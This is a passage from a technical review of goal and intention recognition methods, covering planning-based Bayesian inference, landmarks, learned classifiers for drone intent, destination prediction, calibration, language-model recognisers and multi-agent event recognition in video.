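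A finite β lets the method tolerate wasted steps. In another grid example, an agent heads for one of six goals by a route that is not the shortest to any of them. The 2009 version would have rejected all six. The 2010 version ranks three of the goals highest at first, then two, and only the true one after eleven steps.

Priors still matter. If only one truck in ten goes to the depot, the depot's posterior probability is 0.67 instead of 0.95. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) found that virtually no method in this line of work uses real priors. Researchers nearly always treat the goals as equally likely. This is convenient in a benchmark, but it would be strange to assume that attacks are as likely as patrols.

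Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, a hacker may be trying to break into, vandalise or steal from any of up to 20 servers, with about 15 candidate goals. With a tenth of the hacker's actions visible, and a planner that guarantees a lowest-cost plan, the true goal always ranked first or tied for first, and an average of 1.8 goals held first place. In a harder problem, where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, the same planner took about 20 minutes per case. A faster planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but it never ranked the right word first with a tenth of the actions visible, and did so only 73% of the time with all of them visible. An inaccurate estimate of either cost can change the sign of D.

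Speed is also a problem when observations keep arriving. Repeating the calculation after each one takes two planner runs per goal, so ten goals and twenty observations require 400 runs. According to Meneguzzi and Pereira, a later method by Vered and Kaminka needs between 10 and 210 runs for the same case.

### Steps that no route can avoid

Using landmarks avoids most of this planning. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal, or an action that every such plan must include. If the only road to the depot passes through a gate, being at the gate is a landmark for the depot. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) computes the landmarks for each goal once and then counts how many the agent has reached.

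The example again uses lettered blocks, which an agent may be stacking to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees the agent lift E off A and put it on D. The agent has then reached 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so the program ranks RED first, at 60%. The program can also allow for missed observations. If an agent must reach landmarks A, B and C in that order and the observer sees it at C, the program counts A and B as reached too.

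The 60% is a measure of progress, not a probability. It also includes three landmarks that the program counted from the starting arrangement, before the agent had done anything. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues found in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) that recognition improves when the program leaves such landmarks out. Pereira and colleagues tried giving more weight to landmarks that few goals share. They also suggest using the count to filter the goals, so that a planner only has to examine those that remain.

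Finding every landmark is, in theory, as hard as planning, so programs use a subset that can be found quickly. The method does not assume that the agent is rational, because even an agent that takes an absurd detour has to pass landmarks such as the gate. The method is less useful in open country, where a column can approach a bridge from many directions and may pass no informative landmark until it arrives.

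### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists reached a similar idea by studying how people understand one another. In the Bayesian inverse planning proposed by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), an observer assumes other people plan more or less rationally, predicts what they would do for each possible goal, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer their goal from what they did. Ramírez and Geffner describe their own work as independent of this research, but Meneguzzi and Pereira write that Ramírez and Geffner borrowed the idea from it.

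Inverse planning usually assigns a probability to each step rather than to a whole plan. At a fork where one road leaves the truck 10 units from the depot and the other leaves it 12, a driver bound for the depot takes the shorter road with probability 0.88 when β is 1. The cost difference gives the same probability for a single choice between two roads. The two methods give different results over a longer journey because inverse planning multiplies the probabilities of all the steps.

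The stepwise approach can handle actions with uncertain outcomes, whereas the 2010 method assumes that every action works as intended and that both sides know the starting situation. But Ramírez and Geffner point out that Baker and colleagues had to compute and store a value for every action in every state for every goal, and needed observations without gaps. In 2011 Ramírez and Geffner extended their method to agents with incomplete information, though planners that handle incomplete information can solve only much smaller problems.

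### Habits, missing goals and bad maps

People often have habits unrelated to cost. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who always walks to the grocery through a park, although another route is just as short. One morning this person sets off in the other direction, which is on a shortest route to both the grocery and the office. An observer who knows the habit would guess the office, but the cost-difference formula gives both goals the same likelihood. Changing β does not help, because it only scales the cost difference, which is zero here.

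Elhadad and colleagues simulated this situation in a small grid with two goals. They compared a recogniser built on the assumption that agents maximise a reward with three that learn from examples of how the agent actually reaches each goal. After seeing 20% to 40% of a journey, the reward-based recogniser had an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5, while the other three scored a perfect 1.0. The F1 score combines missed goals and wrong guesses. However, the habit was artificial and was the same in the examples and the test. When the agent had no habits and took the shortest routes, the reward-based recogniser did better than the others on very short observations. With four goals and a tenth of the journey visible, it scored 0.72 and they scored 0.60 to 0.64. An agent that knows a recogniser relies on it acting rationally can also exploit this by deliberately taking a wasteful route.

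A list of goals is still necessary, even in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), which gives the task to language models. Adding "other" to the list is harder here than with a plan library, because a planner cannot calculate D for an unspecified goal. The likelihoods do give some warning if the observer checks them before converting them to posteriors. If the truck's route had a D of 3 for both the depot and the town, each likelihood would be 0.05, which suggests that the truck is going somewhere else, but the posteriors would be 0.5 each and would not show this.

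Errors in the model of the world can be just as damaging. Suppose a bridge on the usual road to the town has collapsed and the observer's map doesn't show it. Reaching the town without the north road now costs 17, not 11. The correct D for the town is −3 and its likelihood is 0.95, so the probability that the truck is going to the depot is 0.48, but the observer, using the old map, still calculates that probability as 0.95.

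Pereira studied two kinds of imperfect model. In the first, the designer does not know all the conditions and effects of an action and marks some as only possible. For example, a truck's ability to ford a river might depend on the season. Pereira adapted landmarks to allow for these possibilities, then tested the result by removing information from complete models. At most levels of missing information, the adapted methods recognised goals more accurately than the originals. In the second kind, a neural network learns from past data how actions change the agent's position and speed, and the recogniser uses that approximation to plan.

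Meneguzzi and Pereira, who did much of this work themselves, report that both approaches are about as accurate as recognition with models written by hand. That is encouraging for anyone who has to model an unfamiliar vehicle or terrain. But the incomplete models in these tests indicated where their gaps were, unlike a map that omits a collapsed bridge. According to *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), earlier methods also all assume that the observer cannot move to get a better view.

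### When a planner writes the test

Researchers usually test these methods on behaviour that a planner generated. Most tests use the problems that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2009, or variations on them, with one sequence of actions for each goal. Real agents can reach the same goal in different ways and may not choose the planner's sequence. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, therefore used a planner that can produce several plans for a goal. They generated five plans for each goal, deleted some of the actions at random, and tested the landmark-based recogniser on what remained. In one block-stacking problem, with half of the actions visible, it identified the right tower in only one of the five versions.

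They then varied how many of the five versions the recogniser had to solve to get credit for a goal. The table shows the percentage of its selected goals that were correct under the most lenient and the strictest standards.

| Actions visible | Most lenient standard | All five versions required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 13 |
| 50% | 91 | 54 |
| 100% | 95 | 93 |

Part of this fall comes from the stricter standard. A recogniser with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would solve all five only about a third of the time, whichever planner produced them. When every action was visible, the choice of plan hardly mattered. The results are good evidence that a single test per goal can miss unreliable performance when most of the behaviour is unobserved.

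They are weaker evidence that the old planner's style was to blame. Abdelwahed and colleagues compare the two sets of problems by accuracy, which was 85% on the old set with a tenth of the actions visible. On the new set it ranged from 76% to 95%, depending on the standard, so the old figure falls within the new range. Accuracy is also a generous measure, because it counts every correctly rejected goal. If a recogniser picks one wrong goal out of 20, it has still correctly rejected 18 others and scores 90%.

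### Probabilities for a hierarchy of tasks

Planning with single actions ignores the way people organise their work into larger tasks. A hierarchical planner keeps the structure of a plan library but also represents the conditions and effects of each action. In 2018 Höller and colleagues used one to recognise goals. Their program returns only the goal with the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations, which can be misleading. Suppose the observations fit a soup plan with a cost of 9 and a stew plan with a cost of 10, but rule out another soup plan with a cost of 5. The program returns soup, although a cook who wanted soup would probably have followed the lower-cost plan.

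*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which received funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, adds probabilities to this approach. It models behaviour in three stages: the agent chooses how to break the goal down into actions, the agent puts those actions in a workable order, and the observer sees some of the actions carried out so far. For each goal, the likelihood of the observations is roughly the probability of the best plan that fits them divided by the probability of the best plan overall. This favours stew in the example, because the best plan for stew also fits the observations.

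In the main test, the program had to identify a meal from more than a thousand combinations of starters, main dishes and desserts. A simplified version used only plan costs. The table shows how often each method's first choice was correct when the observer saw every action up to a given point.

| Part of the plan carried out | Three-stage model | Costs only | Höller's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
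| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.3% | 91.5% |

The three-stage model is better early on, when a warning would be most useful, and worse from the 60% stage onwards. The probabilistic versions also took longer, at 23.9 seconds per case against 5.1. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their model's first three choices included the right meal 71.8% of the time at the 40% stage. That could help someone who can prepare for three possibilities, but comparing it with a program that makes only one guess is unfair. On a second set of problems, the model's top three contained the right goal 65% of the time after a tenth of the plan, against 30% for Höller's program, and both reached 100% by three tenths.

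Here too, the test data came from a planner. Zhang and colleagues note that it generated the meals by minimising cost, which favours the methods that rank goals by cost. Those methods might therefore lose their late advantage with human cooks, who don't always make a dish in the lowest-cost way.

People also do things unrelated to their goal. Zhang and colleagues took a sequence of actions for making spaghetti carbonara and added a stray one, putting milk in a second container. Höller's program inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When the stray action was instead adding spaghetti to a third container, the program found no explanation. In theory, the new framework would lower the probability of carbonara without eliminating it. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they had no planner that could insert unrelated actions into a plan.

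## Can intentions be learned from data?

A designer who uses a plan library or a planner has to describe how agents behave before the program can recognise anything. A learned classifier gets this information from examples. Each example is a stretch of recorded behaviour with a label such as "attack" or "retreat", and training adjusts the classifier to make its outputs match the labels.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty*, trained a classifier of this kind for combat drones. Its input is nine readings taken at each of 12 successive moments. The readings are speed, acceleration, height, distance, heading, bearing, strength of radar reflection, whether the drone's own radar is on, and whether something is jamming it. The classifier outputs a probability for each of six labels: attack, retreat,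 electronic interference, surveillance, reconnaissance and feint.

Most such classifiers are recurrent neural networks, which take in the moments one at a time and keep a running summary in the form of a list of numbers. Teng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets*, used a common type in which the summary h changes at each step t by the rule

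h(t) = (1 − z) × h(t − 1) + z × h′

The network calculates h′, a proposed new summary, from the current readings and the old summary. The weight z lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on the readings. When z is near 0, the old summary stays almost unchanged, so a radar that came on at the second moment can still affect the result at the twelfth. A final layer turns the summary into a score for each label, and the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes the network's internal weights to raise the probability of the correct label.

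The network directly estimates the probability of a label given the observations, and no part of it corresponds to a plan or a step. The methods in the previous sections instead estimate the probability of the observations given a plan and then apply a prior. The network's prior comes from the share of each label in its training examples. In Niu and colleagues' data, 16% of the examples are attacks, 17% are feints and none are harmless flights.

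The mix of attacks and patrols in the training data can badly distort a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives a new flight a 0.8 probability of being an attack. If only one real flight in a hundred is an attack, the correct odds are 4 to 99 rather than 4 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.04. An engineer can make this correction, but needs an estimate of how common attacks are, just as the designer of a Bayesian network does.

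### High scores and unfamiliar flights

Niu and colleagues used 16,000 examples and kept 3,200 for testing. Their network chose the right label 98.25% of the time, against 86.31% for a plain recurrent network and 95.96% for the best competing method. With half the data missing, its accuracy fell to 73%. Other recent scores are similar. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework and Method for Intention Recognition to Counter Drones*, report over 96% for four intentions in simulation. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, generated their own data because they found no public dataset. They inferred intent with rules rather than a trained network, and report 93% in a case study of eight targets.

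A classifier can get such scores by learning the particular manoeuvres in its data. *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers on new manoeuvres. It used 990 simulated drone flights produced by 22 flight programs, each written to carry out one of five intentions: transit, reconnaissance, probe (approaching a boundary without committing to an attack), strike or escape. Each flight's label is the intention of its program. Each test held back one entire program per intention, so a recogniser that had learned some ways of making a strike had to identify another.

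Their own recogniser is a small vision-language model, which they trained further on 576 of the flights. It receives 30 radar readings, calculated features such as the speed of approach to the target, one camera image and written definitions of the intentions. It identified the intention correctly in 71.6% of test flights, compared with 67.9% for the best network using radar alone and 49.8% for a version of Niu and colleagues' network. The table shows how many flights of each kind the two best methods identified. The escape figures can be calculated from the overall accuracies because each intention had the same number of test flights.

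| Intention | Best radar-only network | Chen and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | 76% | 94% |
| Reconnaissance | 99% | 72% |
| Probe | 3% | 24% |
| Strike | 89% | 94% |
| Escape | 73% | 73% |

Both methods miss most probes, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to guard a site. The new model does slightly worse than the radar-only network when only the first quarter of the readings is available, but does better by the time half are available.

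The difference between the two methods is uncertain. Each test has 225 flights, but these come from only five new programs, each flown in three landscapes with 15 combinations of drone and payload. Accuracy varied by about five points between the three tests, which is more than the gap between the methods. The drop from 98% to 50% for Niu and colleagues' design cannot be attributed to unfamiliarity alone, because Chen and colleagues adapted the network, gave it only positions and velocities, and had far fewer flights to train it on. In the simulation, a drone carrying a missile is also as likely to be in transit as to be making a strike, which removes a cue that a guard would use.

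### Where the labels come from

In a simulation, somebody has to decide what counts as an attack. Teng and colleagues took 10,000 examples from a combat simulator, labelled them by computer using rules for seven intentions, and had experts correct the ambiguous ones. Their network agreed with those labels 90.5% of the time. Niu and colleagues describe their labels as a way of capturing a decision-maker's experience, and neither study's labels record what an enemy pilot was actually trying to do.

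A high score can therefore mean that the network has learned the labelling rules. Suppose the rules match pilots' true intentions in 70% of cases, and a network agrees with the rules in 98%. Its accuracy about true intentions must then lie between 68% and 72%, but testing against the same labels would show only the 98%. *An air target intention data extension and recognition model* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2025) addresses the scarcity of data by extending the dataset. This can help a network fit the labels without showing whether the labels are correct.

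Feints illustrate the problem. Niu and colleagues define a feint as a simulated attack meant to deceive, and their network identifies about 98% of them. A competent feint should produce nearly the same readings as an attack until the aircraft turns away, so the score suggests that the feints in the data differ from the attacks in some way that a real opponent would try to remove. Teng and colleagues' network did confuse some feints with attacks, which they attribute to the similarity between the two and the deception involved.

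One way to obtain true labels is to assign the goals. In *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, Fitch and Kvam (2026) had 79 people steer a ship on a screen with instructions to attack, avoid or inspect a computer-controlled ship. They then asked 281 other people to identify the goals of the eight best players from video clips lasting between one and ten seconds. Networks given the same task did better than the human judges. But the players were students with a joystick who had no reason to hide their goals, and choosing the most successful ones probably made the goals easier to recognise. Military exercises could use the same method with trained crews, though their rules limit what the opposing side may do.

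### Conditioning a track on its destination

Labels are much easier to get for destinations, because the end of a track shows where the agent went. *Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions* (2015), by Ahmad, Godsill and colleagues, describes a method for predicting destinations that does not need a set of labelled tracks.

A tracking program already contains a motion model, which gives the probability of an object's next position from its current state. The simplest is a random walk, in which the object drifts in no preferred direction and its position becomes less certain the further ahead the program predicts. If the observer assumes that the object will reach a particular destination at a particular time, the possible paths are fixed at both ends and spread out in between. The observer makes this assumption for each candidate destination in turn and calculates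 how probable the observed track is under each. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) explains that the program can set the destination by adding an imaginary sensor report that places the object there.

For a random walk with exact position reports, and the same arrival time T for every destination, the likelihood of the track up to time t given destination d is proportional to

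exp(−|d − x(t)|² / (2σ²(T − t))) / exp(−|d − x(0)|² / (2σ²T))

Here x(0) is the starting position, x(t) is the current position, and σ² is the rate at which the object's position spreads in each direction. The numerator is large if the object can still easily reach d in the time left. The denominator corrects for how easily the object could have reached d from the start, so a destination is not favoured merely for being close to the starting point.

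Suppose a drone may be flying to either of two power stations. Both are 8 km east of its starting point, one 3 km to the north and the other 3 km to the south. The flight will take 10 minutes, σ² is 1 km² per minute, and the stations have equal priors. After 5 minutes, the drone is 4 km east and 1 km north of its starting point. The squared distances to the stations are 20 and 32 km², and the denominators cancel because both stations are equally far from the start. The northern station is more likely by a factor of exp(12/10), or about 3.3, so its probability is 0.77. If the drone is still 1 km north after 8 minutes, the factor is exp(12/4), or about 20, and the probability rises to 0.95 because the drone has less time to turn south.

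An observer who doesn't know the arrival time can repeat the calculation for several possible times and average the likelihoods, weighted by the prior probability of each time. The tracking program handles errors in sensor reports as it normally would. The method also works with better motion models, including some in which the destination pulls on the object throughout the journey.

Unlike the planning methods in the previous section, the method in *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (Liang, Ahmad and Godsill, 2023) does not need a fixed list of destinations. It models the object as following an invisible leader whose position represents the current goal, which can lie anywhere and change during the flight. A particle filter estimates the object's movement and goal together, and they tested it on simulated data and real radar measurements. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention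 Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* also lets the goal change. Its program ran about 547 times a second in tests that included a real four-rotor drone.

As with the column driving to the ridge, knowing the destination is not enough to determine the purpose. A drone flying to the northern power station may be going to photograph it, bomb it or inspect its cables.

### When to be unsure

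Bhutia and colleagues argue that in combat an uncertain answer is better than a wrong one. A recogniser must therefore be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 0.8, it is right about 80% of the time. Accuracy alone does not measure calibration, because a program that is right 70% of the time may give a probability near 1 in every case.

Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested calibration on recordings of real vehicles at roundabouts and pedestrians at intersections. Cars entering a roundabout follow much the same arc whichever exit they will take, so a good recogniser should divide the probability among the exits until a car starts to leave. The WoRD program learns from recorded tracks how agents move towards a given point, using a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible path by many small corrections. For each possible exit, the program generates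 paths that lead there, steers them towards the observed positions and measures how well they fit. It then applies Bayes' rule. This approach resembles the bridge method but replaces the random walk with a learned model of movement.

The baseline was a recurrent classifier trained on the same tracks. Every test used a location absent from the training data. The Brier score in the table is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. It ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for certainty in a wrong answer.

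| | Classifier | WoRD |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: first choice correct | 63% | 71% |
| Vehicles: Brier score | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Pedestrians: first choice correct | 57% | 66% |
| Pedestrians: Brier score | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Anschel and Keren also report how often each method gave a probability of at least 0.92 to a wrong exit. For vehicles, the rates are 48% for the classifier and 14% for WoRD, supposedly as shares of all the moments tested. The classifier's figure cannot be right on that definition, because its first choice was correct 63% of the time, which leaves at most 37% for errors. The vehicle figures are possible if they are shares of the wrong predictions, in which case the classifier was confidently wrong at about 18% of all moments and WoRD at about 4%. That is still a large difference, and WoRD's Brier scores are also better.

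They blame the classifier's overconfidence on its training, which rewards it for putting all the probability on the labelled goal, but this explanation is incomplete. If a hundred cars follow the same arc and half take each of two exits, the classifier scores best in training by giving each exit a probability of 0.5. But real arcs always differ slightly, and a network trained on limited data can memorise differences that happened to go with one exit. More recordings would help with roundabouts, but there are few real attacks to record.

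Like a plan library, a classifier can only choose among the intentions it was given. WoRD can accept a new list of destinations without retraining, so Anschel and Keren tested it on a simple simulated problem with the true destination left off the list. A filter with a hand-written model of movement put all its probability on a wrong destination in all 200 cases. WoRD gave a wrong destination a probability of 0.9 or more in only 3% of cases, but the highest probability it gave any destination still averaged 0.80, which is far too high when every available answer is wrong.

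### How much knowledge learning saves

Teng and colleagues argue that older methods are hard to build because someone has to extract and formally describe what military experts know. A network can learn the same knowledge from labelled examples. Learning has this advantage when real recordings are plentiful. In Anschel and Keren's tests, the hand-written filter chose the right goal 81% of the time in a simple simulated world but only 31% of the time with real pedestrians. WoRD, retrained on real tracks, fell from 85% to 66%. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses learned behaviour instead of hand-written action models to recognise teams.

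To learn hostile intentions from data, people still have to write the simulator, choose the labels and decide which readings matter. Knowledge built in by hand can also improve a learned system. Fitch and Kvam got their best results by giving a network summary statistics together with quantities from a psychological model, such as the distance a player prefers to keep from the other ship. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, adding hand-designed features to radar and camera data raised the F1 score from 67.5 to 75.7.

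Language models could reduce the need for training data much further, since they have already learned a great deal about how people and machines behave. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested four of them without any training or examples for the task. Each model received the rules of a small artificial world, the starting situation, a list of possible goals and some of the agent's actions. The worlds involved stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by truck and handling containers with dockside robots. The paper compared the models with the landmark method, which counts the unavoidable steps an agent has completed.

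The models could return several goals tied for first place, and an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among them. Problems had about 14 possible goals on average.

| Method | Correct, 10% of actions visible | Correct, 50% visible | Correct, all visible | Goals returned, 10% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 4.6 |
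| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 0.1 |

When few actions are visible, GPT-OSS scores higher than the landmark method, largely because it returns nearly four times as many goals. After adjusting for the length of the lists, the landmark method leads by 39% to 28%. GPT-4o hardly benefits from more evidence. Its explanations often contradict its scores, and it tends to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 once inferred an entirely wrong stack of ten blocks even though every action was visible. Qwen often returned nothing.

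Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, did much better than GPT-5.4, probably because it reasoned more about each problem. GPT-OSS produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200, not many more than GPT-4o. The prompt also required scores before any explanation, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to guess the scores and then justify them. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these results are a poor guide to what those models can do.

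The worlds in that study are also tidy, with every visible action reported exactly. For drones, *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security* (2025) proposes using language models that also accept images and other sensor data. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this approach with a model of only two billion parameters and told it what each drone was carrying. Without training on the task, it identified 20% of the intentions, the same as guessing among five labels. The same model identified 72% as part of their own recogniser, after training on labelled flights and with more detailed information about each drone's movements.

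## How are events and plans involving several agents recognised?

An observer can recognise some plans only by considering several agents together. For example, a man puts down a bag and makes a phone call, and someone else picks up a bag and walks away. A program that analysed each person separately would have no reason to report either, because both are doing something ordinary. But if it is the same bag, and the man is still on the phone, it looks like a theft.

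Event recognition means detecting a defined activity, often one with several participants, in video or tracking data. Researchers took it up partly because guards spend many hours watching video in which nothing happens. Armies have the same problem. *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, 2010) cites a newspaper report that military drones collected about 24 years of video in 2009 alone.

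### One thread for each person

*Multi-Agent Event Recognition* (Hongeng and Nevatia, 2001) divides an event into action threads, each carried out by a single actor, and describes how the threads relate in time. *Video-Based Event Detection* (Hongeng, 2003) explains the system step by step. One fixed camera films people and vehicles from a distance. The footage does not show what people's hands are doing, so the main evidence is the outline of each moving object and its path over the ground. The designer gives the system the locations of fixed objects, such as a phone booth, and the events to look for.

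The lowest level deals with short movements. For example, a Bayesian network for "approaching the object" uses a person's track to check whether they are getting closer to the object, heading towards it and slowing down. Hongeng estimated the probabilities from 600 frames of examples. For each new frame, the network calculates how probable an approach is compared with the alternatives.

The next level joins these movements into a thread. "Taking an object" consists of approaching it, standing close to it and then moving with it. A finite-state model has one state for each phase and transitions between successive phases. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, a phase is equally likely to end at any frame, however long it has lasted. Hongeng's version adds a probability for each duration, so it can represent that people usually stand beside a bag for a few seconds before picking it up.

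The starting time of each phase is unknown, so the program has to add up the probabilities of every possible set of starting times. With n phases and T frames, there are roughly Tⁿ sets, and each takes about n calculations, so the total number of calculations grows as nTⁿ. For three phases and 100 frames, that is about three million.

Dynamic programming, which stores intermediate results and reuses them, avoids most of this work. Let F(i, t) be the weight of the hypothesis that the person has finished the earlier phases and is in phase i at frame t. Then

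F(i, t) = Σ F(i − 1, s) × a × B(i, s, t), summed over all frames s before t

Here s is the frame at which phase i began, and a is the probability of moving to phase i from the previous phase. B(i, s, t) measures how well the frames from s to t fit phase i, including whether the phase has lasted a plausible time. The starting times of the earlier phases don't appear, because F(i − 1, s) already includes all of them. At frame T, the program adds up at most T terms for each of the n phases, or at most nT in total. In the example, that is 300 calculations instead of three million, and the result is the same.

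### Theft at a phone booth

The highest level connects the threads of different people. Hongeng's main example has a caller, a bag and a third person, and defines the theft by these threads:

- The caller brings in the bag.
- The caller uses the phone.
- The third person takes the bag.
- The third person moves away from the caller, or the bag does.

The caller must start bringing in the bag before starting to use the phone. The taking must happen during the call and overlap with the moving away. "Before", "during" and "overlaps" come from a logic of time intervals, which depends only on the order in which threads start and end, so the definition fits a call of any length.

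The program may detect the same thread more than once, since people approach things, stop and approach again. For each relation, it looks for the detections with the highest combined probability that are in the right order. Where the definition allows alternatives, it uses the more probable one. Here is an invented case:

| Thread | Frames | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caller brings in the bag | 10–50 | 0.90 |
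| Caller uses the phone | 60–300 | 0.80 |
| Third person takes the bag (first detection) | 180–220 | 0.70 |
| Third person takes the bag (second detection) | 320–350 | 0.95 |
| Third person moves away | 200–260 | 0.90 |

The second detection of the taking is more probable, but it comes after the call has ended, so only the first fits. The score for the theft is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.45. A program that ignored the order would have used the second detection and scored the theft at 0.62.

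The score measures how well the video fits the definition. It is not the probability of a theft, because the calculation includes no prior for thefts and no evidence about who is allowed to take the bag. A friend who carries the bag to the car while the caller finishes talking would get the same score as a thief. The same difficulty arises in detecting abandoned luggage, where the program has to work out who owns a bag from movements alone.

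Hongeng reports 96.7% accuracy in distinguishing competing single-thread events performed by 30 people and vehicles, which is consistent with 29 correct answers out of 30. In one task, the program had to decide whether a vehicle was going through a checkpoint or avoiding it. Such tasks are easier than finding a few thefts among thousands of ordinary phone calls, because the program only has to choose between events that the designer has described.

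Two further tests used altered tracks. In 40 simulated sequences with small random errors (standard deviation 6.68 cm), performance fell by 5%. When Hongeng simulated large differences in how people carry out an event, along with some serious tracking mistakes, the system detected 81% of events, with 16% false alarms. The second test is probably a better guide to real use. Hongeng notes that when the camera is mounted low, an error of a few pixels can shift a person's estimated position by several metres, far more than 6.68 cm.

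Groups also take much longer to analyse. If each of five threads has three possible detections, there are 243 combinations to check, and every further thread triples that number. On a computer that was already old in 2003, the program analysed a checkpoint sequence with two objects at 43.6 frames a second. It took 994 seconds to analyse the 460 frames of "steal by blocking", a sequence with four objects, or about two seconds a frame. These times don't include finding and tracking the objects.

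### Eleven players and a plan

American football is a good test of group recognition because the team agrees on a play in advance and the coach has a diagram of it. Intille and Bobick (2001), in *Recognizing planned, multi-person action*, tried to identify plays from player paths that people had marked by hand on the video. The details are in Intille's doctoral thesis, *Visual Recognition of Multi-Agent Action* (Intille, 1999).

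They describe a play by the goals of individual players, such as dropping back to throw or catching a pass, and by the order of those goals. The system has three layers:

- More than 60 small Bayesian networks estimate, frame by frame, whether a player is pursuing a particular goal.
- A set of functions compares these estimates over time to judge whether one goal came before another, or at about the same time.
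- A larger network for each play, typically with about 188 nodes, combines the judgements into a probability that the team is carrying out that play.

The relations work rather like votes, with weights that the designer chooses. If the system misses one player's block, the play loses a little support. In the phone-booth example, by contrast, failing to detect someone taking the bag would reduce the score to almost nothing. The voting method treats most of the votes as independent once the play is known, although many depend on the same movements, so it can count the same evidence twice, as with the two reports of the column's turn. Intille defends this simplification by pointing out that classifiers with equally unrealistic assumptions often choose the right answer.

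The system has models of ten plays. In 25 recordings of these plays, it gave the highest score to the right one 21 times and ranked it second the other four times. In three of the four errors, it confused the same two plays, which differ mainly in an optional move by one player that the models leave out. Choosing at random among ten plays would give two or three correct answers, so 21 is a good result. However, Intille tested the models on the same recordings he used to develop them, and acknowledges that a larger set of new plays would be a useful test.

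Four more recordings showed plays for which the system had no complete model. It should have given them low scores, but its best matches scored between 0.57 and 0.72, as high as some correctly recognised plays. Intille calls the result discouraging. A cut-off of 0.73 would have rejected all four unknown plays, but also three of the 21 correct answers from the earlier recordings, and it would have accepted all four wrong ones. This cut-off was also chosen after seeing the results, and four plays are too few to show that it would work again.

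The system also had information that a surveillance camera would not provide. The recordings labelled every track with the player's position. Eleven tracks can fit eleven roles in almost 40 million ways, but the labels were enough for the program to find the right assignment each time. The eleven players were also known to be on the same team. Intille argues that an observer can recognise a well-structured team plan from its coordination, without modelling what the members believe about one another's intentions. He concedes that ruling out coincidence may require such a model. Coincidence matters little in football, but two strangers who leave a station by the same exit may look just as coordinated as two accomplices.

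### A grammar for a car park

Ivanov and Bobick (1999), in *Recognition of Multi-Agent Interaction in Video Surveillance*, describe group activities with a probabilistic grammar, much as Pynadath and Wellman did for individual drivers. *Video surveillance of interactions* (Ivanov, Stauffer and colleagues, 1999) sets out the system's three parts: a tracker that follows people and cars, an event generator that turns their tracks into discrete events, and a parser that fits the events to the rules of the grammar.

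A rule might define a drop-off as a sequence in which a car enters and stops, a person appears beside it and walks away, and the car leaves. In a busy car park, these events are mixed with those of other people and cars, so an ordinary parser would fail. Ivanov and Bobick extended the parsing method to handle several agents in a single parser and to discard inconsistent interpretations. For example, a consistency check could reject a drop-off in which one car stops and a different car drives away.

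Hongeng objects that grammar-based methods assume the basic actions have already been detected and separated reliably. This is a fair worry about grammars in general, but Ivanov and Bobick tried to address it in *Recognition of visual activities and interactions by stochastic parsing*. Their detectors only propose candidate events, and the grammar adds longer-range constraints that help to choose among them. If a detector is unsure whether a person got out of a car or merely walked past it, the car's immediate departure makes a drop-off more likely. Ivanov and Bobick report that the system correctly identified pick-ups and drop-offs in video of a real car park.

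Researchers now have much better recordings. *RetailAction* (Mazzini, Raimondi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of real customers handling products in shops, filmed by several cameras at once. Programs must find where and when each interaction happens, whereas many earlier datasets only labelled whole videos. Several views should help with some of the tracking errors that Hongeng had, and he listed multiple cameras as future work. But each interaction involves one customer and one product, so the task is close to recognising the single thread "take object". A system for detecting shoplifting would still need to connect each interaction with what the customer and any companions did before and afterwards.

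### Who is working with whom?

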